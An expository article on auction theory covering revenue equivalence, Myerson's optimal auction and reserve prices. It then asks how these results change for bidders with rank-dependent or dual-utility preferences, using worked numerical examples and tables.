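# Revenue equivalence and optimal auctions when buyers do not maximise expected utility

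## Revenue equivalence and Myerson's optimal auction for risk-neutral bidders

Revenue equivalence is the result that two auctions bring the seller the same revenue on average if they award the object in the same way and leave a bidder with the lowest possible value equally well off. Under these conditions, it doesn't matter whether the winner pays her own bid or the runner-up's, or whether the losers also pay. William Vickrey found the first cases in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). Roger Myerson proved a general theorem in *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) and used the same reasoning to derive the auction that earns a seller the most.

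Both results assume risk-neutral bidders, who judge an auction by the money they expect to gain from it. Real bidders may not be risk-neutral. They might, for instance, weight probabilities non-linearly and treat an even chance of a prize as worth much less than half the prize. Economists have had to rework the theory for such bidders, and how much of it still holds depends on where the original argument used risk neutrality.

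### The model

A seller has one object, which is worth nothing to him if he keeps it, and n bidders want it. Each bidder knows her value θ, which is what the object is worth to her in money. The seller and her rivals know only that θ is an independent draw from a distribution F, with a density f that is positive everywhere between 0 and 1. (Any other interval would do.) Values are private, meaning that learning a rival's value would not change a bidder's estimate of her own, as it might if the object were a painting and the rival knew it was a copy. In the simplest example, there are two bidders and values are uniform on [0, 1], so F(θ) = θ.

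Game theory could not analyse this situation until it was extended to include players who know things that others do not. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, credits Vickrey and John Harsanyi with this extension.

A seller can choose from many kinds of auction, with features such as sealed bids, falling clocks, entry fees and refunds for losers. Myerson simplified the choice with the revelation principle. Any auction, together with the strategies that bidders use in equilibrium, can be replaced with a direct mechanism, in which each bidder privately reports a value to the seller. The seller works out what a bidder with that value would have bid in the original auction and applies the original rules, so truthful reports lead to the same outcome. No bidder gains by misreporting, because she would then have gained in the original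 auction by bidding as if she had a different value. Economists call such a mechanism incentive compatible. The seller can therefore consider only incentive compatible direct mechanisms without missing a better auction.

To a single bidder such a mechanism comes down to two numbers for each report she could make. Q(θ) is the probability that she wins when she reports θ, averaged over the values her rivals might have. T(θ) is her expected payment, averaged in the same way. Her payoff V(θ) is the certain sum that she finds as good as taking part truthfully, and for a risk-neutral bidder that is just her expected gain:

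V(θ) = θQ(θ) − T(θ).

She can stay away, so V(θ) must not be negative. In *Preliminary notes on auction design*, kcb (2008) points out that the formula contains two kinds of risk neutrality, because the payoff is linear both in the probability of winning and in money. Linearity in money makes a bidder indifferent between paying a fixed sum and paying a random one with the same mean.

### How the allocation fixes payoffs

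Consider a bidder of value θ who is tempted to imitate someone with a slightly lower value s. If she reports s, she wins as often as that person does and pays as much on average. The only difference is that the object is worth θ − s more to her each time she wins. Imitation therefore gives her V(s) + (θ − s)Q(s), and incentive compatibility requires that this be no better than telling the truth. The bidder of value s must likewise not want to imitate her. Put together, the two conditions are

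(θ − s)Q(s) ≤ V(θ) − V(s) ≤ (θ − s)Q(θ).

Two things follow. Q(s) cannot exceed Q(θ), so a bidder with a higher value must win at least as often. And if one divides through by θ − s and lets s approach θ, both ends close in on the same number wherever Q is continuous, which leaves the envelope formula

V′(θ) = Q(θ), or equivalently V(θ) = V(0) + ∫₀^θ Q(x) dx.

Myerson also shows the converse. If Q is non-decreasing and payoffs satisfy the formula, no bidder gains by reporting a false value, whether it is close to the true one or far from it. The seller can therefore choose any non-decreasing Q that is feasible with a single object and use the formula to determine the payments.

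The imitator's payoff was easy to write down only because values are independent, so a bidder's own value gives no information about her rivals' values. In Myerson's example without independence, two bidders each have a value of 10 or 100, and their values match with probability 2/3. The seller attaches a side bet to every report of 10, under which the bidder pays 30 if her rival reports 100 and receives 15 if her rival reports 10. A bidder whose value is 10 expects to break even on this bet. A bidder with a value of 100 who reports 10 expects to lose 15, since her rival probably also has a value of 100. With such bets the seller can extract the full value of the object, 70 on average, and leave the bidders with no expected surplus. When values are independent, a bidder who falsely reports 10 expects the same from any such bet as one who reports 10 honestly, so the seller cannot use it to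 tell them apart.

The formula V′(θ) = Q(θ) is a case of the envelope theorem. When a bidder is already choosing optimally, a small change in her circumstances alters her payoff only through its direct effect, because adjusting her choice has no first-order effect on it. Here, if her value rises by one cent, the direct effect is one more cent whenever she wins. Textbook versions of the theorem restrict the available choices, and Sinander (2019), in *The converse envelope theorem*, notes that these restrictions exclude the revenue-maximising auction, where the winning probability jumps. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the formula holds for any set of choices, at every point where the payoff has a derivative. Their theorem does not need risk neutrality, which is used to show that the direct effect equals Q(θ).

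### Revenue equivalence

Turning the definition of the payoff around gives the expected payment:

T(θ) = θQ(θ) − V(θ) = θQ(θ) − ∫₀^θ Q(x) dx − V(0).

The right-hand side depends only on Q and V(0). So if two incentive compatible mechanisms have the same allocation and give a bidder with the lowest value the same payoff, every bidder gets the same payoff in both (payoff equivalence) and makes the same expected payment, and the seller earns the same expected revenue (revenue equivalence).

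Suppose there are two bidders with uniform values, the bidder with the higher value always wins, and a bidder with a value of 0 gets nothing. Then Q(θ) = θ, and the formulas give V(θ) = T(θ) = θ²/2. Each bidder pays 1/6 on average, so the two together pay 1/3 on average. This calculation does not assume a particular payment rule, and it covers at least three familiar ones.

In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Vickrey's argument for bidding one's true value is that a bidder's own bid never sets the price she pays. Bidding lower can only make her miss purchases at prices below her value, and bidding higher can only add purchases at prices above it. In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, so everyone bids below her value. The expected payment T(θ) is the bid times the probability of winning Q(θ), so the bid must be T(θ)/Q(θ) = θ/2.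 (Brown University's lecture notes *The Envelope Theorem* give the same derivation for any number of bidders.) In an all-pay auction everyone pays her own bid, win or lose, so the bid must equal the expected payment, θ²/2. For a bidder with a value of 0.8, who wins with probability 0.8, the three auctions compare as follows.

| Format | Her bid | Payment if she wins | Payment if she loses | Expected payment |
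|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 0.80 | 0.40 on average | 0 | 0.32 |
| First-price | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.32 |
| All-pay | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Rasmusen (2006) adds the ascending auction and the descending or "Dutch" auction to the list of formats that earn the same expected revenue. Vickrey had already computed the case of uniformly distributed values for any number of bidders. With n bidders, each bids (n − 1)/n times her value in a first-price auction, and the first-price and second-price auctions both bring in (n − 1)/(n + 1) on average.

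He also computed the spread around that average. With two bidders, the variance of the price is four times as large in the second-price auction as in the first-price auction, and so is the variance of the winner's gain. Risk-neutral bidders are indifferent to this difference. Vickrey said he was assuming a linear utility function to avoid dealing with attitudes to risk. In *Optimal Auctions* (1981), Riley and Samuelson proved a version of the equivalence theorem independently of Myerson and called risk neutrality crucial to it.

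### Virtual values

If the allocation determines revenue, a seller who wants more revenue has to change the allocation. To see which one is best, average T(θ) over all the values a bidder might have. The seller's expected revenue from her is

∫₀¹ [θQ(θ) − V(θ)] f(θ) dθ.

The awkward part is V(θ), which is itself an integral of Q. Integration by parts gets rid of it. By the envelope formula, a higher winning probability at value x raises the payoff of every bidder whose value is above x, and a bidder is in that position with probability 1 − F(x). The average payoff is therefore V(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − F(x))Q(x) dx, and expected revenue from one bidder becomes

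∫₀¹ ψ(θ)Q(θ)f(θ) dθ − V(0), where ψ(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ).

The virtual value ψ(θ) is the seller's net gain in expected revenue from selling to a bidder of value θ. He can charge her up to θ, but letting her win more often makes her report more attractive to bidders with higher values, so he has to leave all of them a little more money so that they still report truthfully. With values uniform on [0, 1], the virtual value is 2θ − 1, which is negative for any value below one half, so selling to such a bidder lowers the seller's expected revenue.

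Summed over bidders, and with V(0) set to zero because the seller has no reason to give money to the lowest value, revenue is the expected value of

ψ(θ₁)q₁ + ψ(θ₂)q₂ + … + ψ(θₙ)qₙ,

where qᵢ is the probability that bidder i gets the object at a particular combination of reports. The qᵢ must not be negative or add up to more than one. Since they describe actual awards of one object, the Border constraint on winning probabilities takes care of itself. The expression is linear in the qᵢ, and the seller's choice at one combination of reports does not affect the weights ψ at any other. So he can solve the problem one combination at a time, and each of these small problems is trivial: give the object to the bidder with the highest virtual value if that is positive, and otherwise keep it.

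The remaining condition is that Q must not decrease. This holds automatically if ψ is increasing, as in the uniform case, because the bidder with the highest value then has the highest virtual value. If ψ falls over some range, Myerson "irons" it, replacing it there with an average so that the seller treats all bidders in the range alike.

When bidders' values are drawn from different distributions, the bidder with the highest virtual value may not have the highest value. Suppose one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and another's is uniform between 0 and 2. Their virtual values are 2θ − 1 and 2θ − 2. If the first has a value of 0.8 and the second a value of 1.2, their virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, so the optimal auction awards the object to the first, who values it less. Handicapping the stronger bidder discourages her from understating her value.

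### The reserve price

When bidders' values have the same distribution and ψ is increasing, the optimal auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price r, where ψ(r) = 0. The bidder with the highest value wins if her value is at least r, and she pays the lowest value she could have reported and still won. With uniform values, r is 1/2.

The condition ψ(r) = 0 also gives the take-it-or-leave-it price p that maximises p(1 − F(p)) for a seller facing a single buyer. The optimal reserve does not depend on the number of bidders, which Riley and Samuelson found surprising. One might have expected a seller with many bidders to rely on competition and set a lower reserve, or to set a higher one because some bidder is bound to have a high value.

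Why refuse to sell an object at a price the seller would be glad to get? Riley and Samuelson explain it by comparing the cases in which a small reserve matters. In the uniform example a reserve of r does harm if both values are below r. This happens with probability r² and costs the seller a price that would have averaged r/3. The reserve helps if exactly one value is below r, since the winner then pays r instead of the loser's value, an average improvement of r/2. This happens with probability 2r(1 − r). For small r the help is of order r² and the harm only of order r³, so some reserve is always worth having. Adding everything up gives an expected revenue of

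1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³,

which is largest at r = 1/2, where it equals 5/12. The seller gains a quarter over the 1/3 he earned without a reserve. In return he is left with the object one time in four, although both bidders would have paid something for it.

By revenue equivalence, other payment rules can also earn 5/12, and Riley and Samuelson constructed some odd examples. In their "sad loser" auction, each of the two bidders pays an entry fee of 1/4 and names a sum. The higher bidder gets the object and keeps her money, while the lower bidder forfeits what she bid. Equilibrium bids grow without limit as a bidder's value approaches 1. In the "Santa Claus" auction, the seller pays everyone who bids at least 1/2, and pays higher bidders more. Both auctions earn exactly 5/12 because bidders with values below 1/2 stay out and the remaining bidder with the highest value wins. The seller earns only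 3/8 under a far more common arrangement, in which one buyer names a price of at least 1/2 and the other has the right to match it, as sitting tenants often do when a house is for sale. The tenant can get the house even when the other buyer values it more, so the allocation is different and revenue equivalence does not apply.

Myerson's derivation has three links:

- (a) The allocation fixes payoffs, through V′(θ) = Q(θ) and the payoff of the lowest value.
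- (b) The allocation and the payoffs together fix expected payments, through T(θ) = θQ(θ) − V(θ).
- (c) Revenue is linear in the winning probabilities, which is why the seller can maximise it value by value.

Each of these can fail separately.

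## Preferences that weight probabilities non-linearly

Suppose a bidder imitates someone whose value is 0.1 below hers and wins half the time. If she is risk-neutral, the chance of the extra 0.1 is worth 0.05 to her. It might be worth less to another bidder, either because he cares less about the second 0.05 than about the first, or because he cares equally about every cent but values an even chance of a gain at less than half of it.

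Economists have mostly modelled the bidder who cares less about the second 0.05, using expected utility theory. An expected-utility maximiser converts each sum of money x into a utility u(x), multiplies each utility by its probability and adds up the results: p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). If u is concave, each further dollar adds less utility than the one before, and she prefers receiving the mean of a lottery for certain to playing the lottery. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, remarks that most people feel a moment's disappointment when they first hear risk aversion explained this way. They expect risk aversion to affect how a person treats probabilities, but expected utility is linear in probabilities.

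### The independence axiom and the Allais choices

The linearity comes from the independence axiom. If someone prefers lottery A to lottery B, the axiom requires her also to prefer "A with probability α, otherwise C" to "B with probability α, otherwise C", for any third lottery C and any α above zero. Machina gives the usual defence in *Choice Under Uncertainty*. Imagine that she must choose between A and B before the toss of a biased coin, and that tails gives her C regardless. Her choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and then she faces the original choice between A and B, so she has no reason to change her mind.

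The French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that lead many people to violate the axiom. The first is between A and B, and the second between C and D. The options below pay in millions of dollars.

| Option | 89 chances in 100 | 10 chances in 100 | 1 chance in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The most common answers are A and D. Within each pair the first column is the same for both options, so by the axiom it should not matter, and without it the two choices are identical. An expected-utility maximiser who takes A must have

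0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0),

and one who takes D must have the reverse. No utility function allows both.

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of expected utility theory, gave these answers when he first saw the problem, and decided on reflection that he had made a mistake. Other people do not reliably reach the same conclusion. In experiments that Machina describes, Kenneth MacCrimmon found that about 60% of answers conformed to the axiom. When he then showed subjects written arguments for and against it, only 20% in one experiment and 50% in another chose the argument in favour. Conformity rose to 75% after interviews with MacCrimmon, who believed that decision makers should learn to follow the axiom.

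Allais also found a simpler violation, the common ratio effect, which appears even in lotteries with a single prize. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80% of subjects preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to a 0.8 chance of 4,000. When the experimenters divided both probabilities by four, 65% preferred a 0.2 chance of 4,000 to a 0.25 chance of 3,000. Expected utility rules out this switch, because dividing both probabilities by four divides both expected utilities by four (taking the utility of nothing as zero).

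Neither effect is universal. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reexamined 81 experiments and called the Allais pattern fragile. It tends to appear when payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters present the lotteries as plain probability distributions instead of in stages. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022), they reviewed 143 experimental designs and found that this effect also depends on the design and is more likely when experimenters scale the probabilities down a long way. The experiments give good reason to consider preferences that are non-linear in probability, but they don't show that any one such preference describes how people choose.

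### Weighting by rank

The obvious way to drop linearity is to replace each probability p with a weight φ(p) and value a lottery at φ(p₁)x₁ + … + φ(pₙ)xₙ. Psychologists used formulas of this sort for decades, but Wakker shows that any non-linear φ leads to cases in which someone prefers a lottery that pays less. Suppose φ(p) = p² and a lottery pays 100 or 99 with equal probability. Each outcome gets a weight of 1/4, so the lottery is worth 49.75. Reducing the 100 to 99 makes the payoff a certain 99, which has a weight of φ(1) = 1, so the lottery's value rises to 99.

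The repair comes from Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*. Instead of weighting the probability of each outcome separately, one weights the probability of getting that outcome or a better one. List the outcomes from best to worst, x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ. The weight on xᵢ is the amount that it adds to the running total:

φ(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − φ(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁).

The weights always add up to φ(1) = 1, so merging two equal outcomes changes nothing and the absurdity disappears. Rank-dependent utility is the sum of the utilities u(xᵢ), each multiplied by its weight. *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* (Quiggin and Wakker, 1994) makes a small, necessary correction to Quiggin's original axioms.

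Dual utility is the special case in which u(x) = x, so that all the non-linearity is in the probabilities. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, derived it from axioms of its own. For a lottery x with non-negative outcomes and distribution F_x, it takes the form

U(x) = ∫₀^∞ φ(1 − F_x(s)) ds.

Without φ, U(x) would be the mean, since the mean of a non-negative lottery is the area under 1 − F_x(s), the probability of getting more than s. Dual utility applies φ to the height of that curve before taking the area. U(x) is the certain sum of money that the agent finds as good as the lottery.

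Take φ(p) = p² again and a lottery that pays 90, 60 or 30, each with probability 1/3.

| Outcome | Probability of this or better | φ of that probability | Weight | Weight × outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 10.00 |
| 60 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 3/9 | 20.00 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 5/9 | 16.67 |

The lottery is worth 46.67 to her, although its mean is 60. If the 30 becomes 120, the 90 becomes the middle outcome and its weight rises from 1/9 to 3/9. The 60 becomes the worst outcome and its weight rises from 3/9 to 5/9. Both weights rise only because the ranks have changed, since the two sums and their probabilities are the same as before.

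With this φ, U(x) is the expected value of the worse of two independent draws from the lottery, because the square of 1 − F_x(s) is the probability that both draws exceed s. Of the nine equally likely pairs of draws in the example, the worse draw is 90 in one, 60 in three and 30 in five, which reproduces the weights. *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes* (Eeckhoudt and Laeven, 2018) uses the better and the worse of two draws to measure risk for dual utility, just as variance is used for expected utility.

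More generally, *Optimal Auctions for Dual Risk Averse Bidders* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the weight on an outcome x is φ′(1 − F(x)) times its probability. If φ is convex, this factor is largest for the worst outcomes. For φ(p) = p², it falls from 2 at the bottom of a continuous distribution to 0 at the top. A dual-utility agent dislikes every increase in spread that leaves the mean unchanged if and only if φ is convex. (Some papers transform the probability of getting x or less. Their function, 1 − φ(1 − p), is concave for a risk-averse agent but represents the same preferences.) Tversky and Kahneman's (1992) version of prospect theory instead uses an inverse-S-shaped function, which gives extra weight to small chances of both very good and very bad outcomes.

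Rank dependence can produce the Allais choices because it can give the one chance in a hundred in the last column a different weight in each choice. In the first choice, that chance is the difference between a 99% chance of winning at least a million, which option B offers, and a certain million. Its weight is 1 − φ(0.99). In the second choice, it is the difference between an 11% and a 10% chance of winning, and its weight is φ(0.11) − φ(0.10). If φ(p) = p³, the two weights are 0.0297 and 0.0003. A person with this φ values B at about 974,000 dollars, so she takes the certain million. She values D at 5,000 dollars and C at 1,331, so she takes D.

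The function φ(p) = p² is not curved enough for this, since it makes B worth 1.02 million. No power of p can produce the common ratio effect either, because dividing both probabilities by four divides both values by the same number. The average of p and p² can produce it. With that function, the 0.8 chance of 4,000 is worth 2,880, less than the certain 3,000, but the 0.2 chance of 4,000 is worth 480, more than the 469 for the 0.25 chance of 3,000.

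### Comonotonic lotteries

Yaari kept an independence axiom but applied it to mixtures of payments instead of mixtures of probabilities. His half-and-half mixture of two lotteries is a portfolio that pays half of each lottery's payment in every state of the world. His axiom is that someone who prefers x to y also prefers a portfolio of x and z to a portfolio of y and z with the same weights, provided the three lotteries are comonotonic.

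Two lotteries are comonotonic if neither ever pays more in a state where the other pays less. Formally, for any two states ω and ω′,

(x(ω) − x(ω′)) · (y(ω) − y(ω′)) ≥ 0.

A share and an option to buy that share are comonotonic, but a house and its fire insurance are not. Owning the house gives anyone who dislikes risk an additional reason to want the insurance. An independence axiom that covered pairs that are not comonotonic would rule out hedging as a motive.

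For comonotonic lotteries, dual utility is additive: U(x + y) = U(x) + U(y). Suppose x pays 90, 60 and 30 in three equally likely states, and y pays 12, 6 and 0. Both lotteries rank the states in the same order, and so does their sum. Under φ(p) = p², the states therefore have the same weights, 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, for x, y and x + y. The value of x is 46.67, the value of y is 3.33, and the value of x + y is 50.

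Now let y pay 0, 6 and 12 instead. By itself it is still worth 3.33, because its distribution is the same. But x + y now pays 90, 66 and 42, which is worth 55.33. The extra 5.33 is the value of the hedge. With a convex φ the agent never values a sum at less than its parts:

U(x + y) ≥ U(x) + U(y).

For φ(p) = p², the proof takes one line. If one draws two states independently, the worse of the two totals is at least the worse draw of x plus the worse draw of y, and taking averages gives the inequality. For other convex functions, Gershkov and colleagues rely on Isaac Meilijson and Arthur Nádas's theorem that, for fixed distributions of x and y, the sum is riskiest when x and y are comonotonic. A dual-utility agent values the comonotonic sum at exactly U(x) + U(y), so a risk-averse one values the sum at least that highly in every other case.

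*On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* (Diecidue and Wakker, 2000) argues that rank dependence and comonotonicity have intuitive and empirical content, contrary to the complaint that they are merely technical devices.

### Constant risk aversion

Adding 10 to every outcome of a lottery raises its dual utility by exactly 10, and doubling every outcome doubles it. Dual utility preferences therefore display constant risk aversion. As defined in Safra and Segal's *Constant risk aversion* (1998), this means that someone's preference between two lotteries does not change when one adds the same constant to all outcomes of both, or multiplies them all by the same positive number. This is a reasonable assumption about a bidder for whom the object is cheap relative to her wealth. A participation fee of 10 should not change her preferences in the rest of the auction, and neither should quoting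 prices in another currency.

Expected utility with an increasing utility function satisfies both invariances only if the function is linear, which makes the agent risk neutral. An agent with u(x) = √x values an even chance of 1 or nothing at 1/4, and multiplying the prize by ten multiplies this value by ten. But adding 1 to both outcomes raises the value to 1.46 instead of 1.25. With u(x) = −e^(−x), adding a constant to both outcomes raises the value by that constant, but the value does not scale with the prize. The agent values an even chance of 1 or nothing at 38% of the prize, and an even chance of 10 or nothing at only 7%.

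Without expected utility there are many more possibilities, and a theorem by Safra and Segal describes them. It adds a condition called diversification: if an agent is indifferent between two lotteries, she likes any portfolio of them at least as much as either alone. Suppose also that her preferences depend only on the distribution of money, are continuous, and never favour less money over more. Then she satisfies diversification and both invariances if and only if

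U(x) = min over φ in Φ of ∫ φ(1 − F_x(s)) ds,

where Φ is a compact set of increasing, convex functions from [0, 1] onto [0, 1]. In other words, she behaves as if she had several dual utilities and valued each lottery by the most pessimistic of them. If Φ contains a single function, she has dual utility.

One direction of the theorem is easy. Each dual utility in the set has both invariances, and taking a minimum preserves them. Each also assigns a sum at least the total value of its parts. The minimum does too, because the weighting function that gives the sum its lowest value gives each part at least that part's own minimum, and diversification follows. It is harder to show that no other preferences qualify.

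Dual utility is also connected to the measurement of inequality, as reflected in the title of Safra and Segal's working paper, *Constant Risk Aversion, The Dual Theory, and the Gini Inequality Index* (1997). If one reads a lottery as a distribution of incomes, dual utility with φ(p) = p² equals the mean income multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. For incomes of 90, 60 and 30, the mean is 60 and the Gini coefficient is 2/9, so dual utility is 60 × 7/9 ≈ 46.67, as found above.

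### What a chance of winning is worth

The simplest risk a bidder faces is whether she gets the object. Let g(p) be the certain sum she finds as good as winning 1 with probability p and nothing otherwise. Under constant risk aversion, g determines her value for every two-outcome lottery. If a lottery pays a with probability p and a smaller sum b otherwise, she values it at b + (a − b)g(p).

*Optimal Auctions: Non-Expected Utility and Constant Risk Aversion* (Gershkov, Moldovanu and colleagues, 2021) lists the binary-lottery weights for several well-known preferences, all in versions linear in money. Faruk Gul's disappointment-averse agent compares each outcome with the certainty equivalent of the whole lottery and gives any outcome below it 1 + β times the weight. An agent with mean-dispersion preferences values a lottery at its mean minus r/2 times the average distance from the mean. In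 Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's theory of loss aversion, the agent compares what she gets with everything else she might have got from the same lottery, and losses count λ times as much as gains. The version below applies this comparison to her total payoff, whereas other versions treat the object and the money separately.

| Preference | g(p) | Range for risk aversion | Worth of an even chance of 1 |
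|---|---|---|---|
| Dual utility | φ(p) | φ convex, not linear | φ(1/2) |
| Gul's disappointment aversion | p/(1 + (1 − p)β) | β > 0 | 1/(2 + β) |
| Mean-dispersion | p − rp(1 − p) | 0 < r ≤ 1 | (2 − r)/4 |
| Kőszegi–Rabin, total payoff | (2 − λ)p + (λ − 1)p² | 1 < λ ≤ 2 | (3 − λ)/4 |

At β = 0, r = 0 and λ = 1, the agent is risk neutral and g(p) = p. The upper limits on r and λ keep g increasing. An agent with λ = 3 would value a free 10% chance of winning 1 at −0.08, so she would pay to avoid it.

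All four functions are convex, but g may not be convex when Φ contains more than one function, because the minimum of two convex functions can have a concave kink where they cross. Two preferences can have the same g but value lotteries with three or more outcomes differently. Dual utility with φ(p) = p² and mean-dispersion preferences with r = 1 have the same g, yet the lottery over 90, 60 and 30 is worth 46.67 under dual utility and 50 under mean-dispersion. Kőszegi–Rabin preferences with λ = 2 give every lottery the same value as dual utility with φ(p) = p².

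From here on, let the two bidders with uniform values have dual utility with φ(p) = p². To a bidder with value θ, a probability p of getting the object for free is worth θp², whereas it would be worth θp if she were risk-neutral. For example, if her value is 0.8 and she wins with probability 0.8, these amounts are 0.512 and 0.64. The two amounts are equal when she is certain to win or certain to lose.

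### Small stakes

The Allais choices involve millions of dollars, and most auctions do not. For modest sums, there is a separate reason to doubt that concave utility explains risk aversion. Suppose someone faces a fair coin toss that wins or loses her ε. The toss has an expected value of zero, so her risk premium is the most she would pay to avoid it. John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow showed that, under expected utility with a smooth u, the premium for a small risk is approximately half the variance times −u″/u′. The variance of the toss is ε², so cutting the stake to a tenth cuts the premium to about a hundredth. Economists call this second-order risk aversion.

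With dual utility and φ(p) = p², the toss is worth −ε + 2ε/4 = −ε/2. The risk premium is therefore ε/2, and because it is proportional to the stake, the agent is first-order risk averse. The table compares this agent with an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility and wealth of 100,000 dollars.

| Win or lose | Premium, logarithmic utility | Premium, dual utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 501 | 5,000 |
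| 1,000 | 5 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 5 |

A bet that pays (1 − p)ε with probability p and loses pε otherwise has a mean of zero. For any constant-risk-averse agent, the premium on this bet is (p − g(p))ε, which is first-order whenever g(p) is below p.

Matthew Rabin's calibration argument is that keeping expected utility and making u more concave leads to absurd behaviour when the stakes are larger. Suppose someone, at any level of wealth, would turn down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110. Since u is concave, gaining 110 dollars adds at least 110 times the marginal utility at the top of that range, and losing 100 subtracts at most 100 times the marginal utility at the bottom. She refuses, so marginal utility must fall by at least one eleventh over the 210 dollars between the bottom and the top. It must fall by at least another eleventh of what remains over the next 210, and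 so on. Summing this shrinking series shows that no gain can be worth more to her than 2,310 dollars would be at her current marginal utility. Going downwards, the series grows, and a loss of 1,700 dollars reduces her utility by more than that. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing 1,700 dollars or gaining a billion.

An agent with φ(p) = p² also refuses an even bet that risks 100 dollars to gain 110. But she accepts any even bet in which the gain is more than three times the loss, so her dislike of small risks does not make her reject large bets with very large gains. For example, she would risk 1,700 dollars to gain anything above 5,100.

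The difference arises because rank-dependent weights depend only on the order of the outcomes. A gap of one cent orders two outcomes just as a gap of a million dollars does, so the unequal weights apply to even a tiny risk. Wakker considered the sudden change in weights when outcomes swap ranks one of the most serious intuitive problems with the approach, but Rabin's argument suggests that it may be an advantage for small stakes.

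This advantage depends on what the bidder includes in the lottery. The premium of ε/2 assumes that the rest of her wealth is certain. Suppose instead that her monthly income is uniformly distributed over a range of 10,000 dollars, and that she evaluates it together with an independent coin toss for 100 dollars. The toss will seldom affect which of two draws is the worse one, so her premium for avoiding it falls from 50 dollars to about 1 dollar. First-order risk aversion over small sums is therefore plausible for a bidder who judges an auction by itself, but much less plausible for one who considers it together with her other financial risks.

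## Why the allocation no longer fixes a bidder's payoff

Link (a) of Myerson's derivation holds because an extra cent of value is worth a cent in every state in which a bidder wins, and a risk-neutral bidder adds up these cents by probability. A bidder with dual utility adds them up by decision weight, so for her

V′(θ) = the total decision weight on the states in which she wins.

Q(θ) does not determine this total. The weight on a state depends on how its outcome ranks among all her possible outcomes, and the payments affect that ranking. The formula holds as long as winning and losing never leave her exactly equally well off, because then a very small change in her value does not change the ranking.

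### How payments rank winning against losing

Suppose there are four equally likely states and the bidder wins in two of them. With φ(p) = p², the weights on the states, from best to worst, are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16.

| Ranking, best to worst | Total weight on winning |
|---|---|
| win, win, lose, lose | 1/16 + 3/16 = 1/4 |
| win, lose, win, lose | 1/16 + 5/16 = 3/8 |
| win, lose, lose, win | 1/16 + 7/16 = 1/2 |
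| lose, win, win, lose | 3/16 + 5/16 = 1/2 |
| lose, win, lose, win | 3/16 + 7/16 = 5/8 |
| lose, lose, win, win | 5/16 + 7/16 = 3/4 |

For a risk-neutral bidder the slope would be 1/2 in every row.

The top and bottom rows are easy to generalise. If she is always better off winning, the probability of doing at least as well as in her worst win is Q, so the wins have a total weight of φ(Q). If she is always better off losing, the losses have a weight of φ(1 − Q), which leaves 1 − φ(1 − Q) for the wins. All other rankings give something in between. With a convex φ, a given slice of probability carries more weight the further down the ranking it lies, so moving wins below losses can only raise the total weight on winning. Hence

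φ(Q(θ)) ≤ V′(θ) ≤ 1 − φ(1 − Q(θ)).

A bidder can be better off losing if the seller compensates losers generously enough, or charges a winner more than the object is worth to her and makes up for it when she loses. Winning is then the bad outcome, so an extra cent of value for the object reaches her when she is doing badly and works like insurance. She cares less about the extra cent when winning is the good outcome, because she is already doing well when she gets it.

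Suppose the two bidders have uniform values and the higher value wins, so that Q(θ) = θ. The seller sets payments so that losing leaves each truthful bidder 0.1 better off than winning. The slope is then 1 − (1 − θ)², and if a bidder with a value of 0 gets nothing, V(θ) = θ² − θ³/3. A bidder with a value of 0.8 pays about 0.335 if she wins and receives about 0.565 if she loses, and this gamble is worth 0.469 to her. No bidder gains by misreporting. If the allocation is the same but the payments always make winning the better outcome, V(θ) = θ³/3, which is 0.171 for a value of 0.8. A risk-neutral bidder with this value would get 0.32 under either set of payments.

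### Why the standard formats still give equal payoffs

The familiar auctions all make winning the better outcome. In first-price and second-price auctions the winner pays less than her value and the loser pays nothing, while in an all-pay auction both outcomes cost the same but only the winner has the object. So in all three V′(θ) = φ(Q(θ)), and

V(θ) = V(0) + ∫₀^θ φ(Q(x)) dx.

If the higher value wins and the lowest value gets nothing, the bidder in the running example gets θ³/3 from each format.

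This is easy to check for the second-price auction. Vickrey's argument for bidding one's true value does not involve probabilities, so it still works for bidders who distort them. Her gain exceeds x if her rival's value is below θ − x, which has probability θ − x. Applying φ and taking the area gives

∫₀^θ (θ − x)² dx = θ³/3.

The price is random here, whereas in a first-price auction the bidder knows what she will pay if she wins. A risk-averse bidder is still indifferent between the two auctions in equilibrium, because the bids differ in a way that offsets her preference for a known price. The seller is not indifferent, because revenue differs between the formats.

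Payoffs are equal across these formats because, under dual utility, the slope depends only on the order of the outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser with a concave u values an extra cent more when a win leaves her with little than when it leaves her with a lot, so for her the slope also depends on the size of the payments. In discussing Eric Maskin and John Riley's 1984 work on such bidders, Gershkov and colleagues note that payoff equivalence fails for them.

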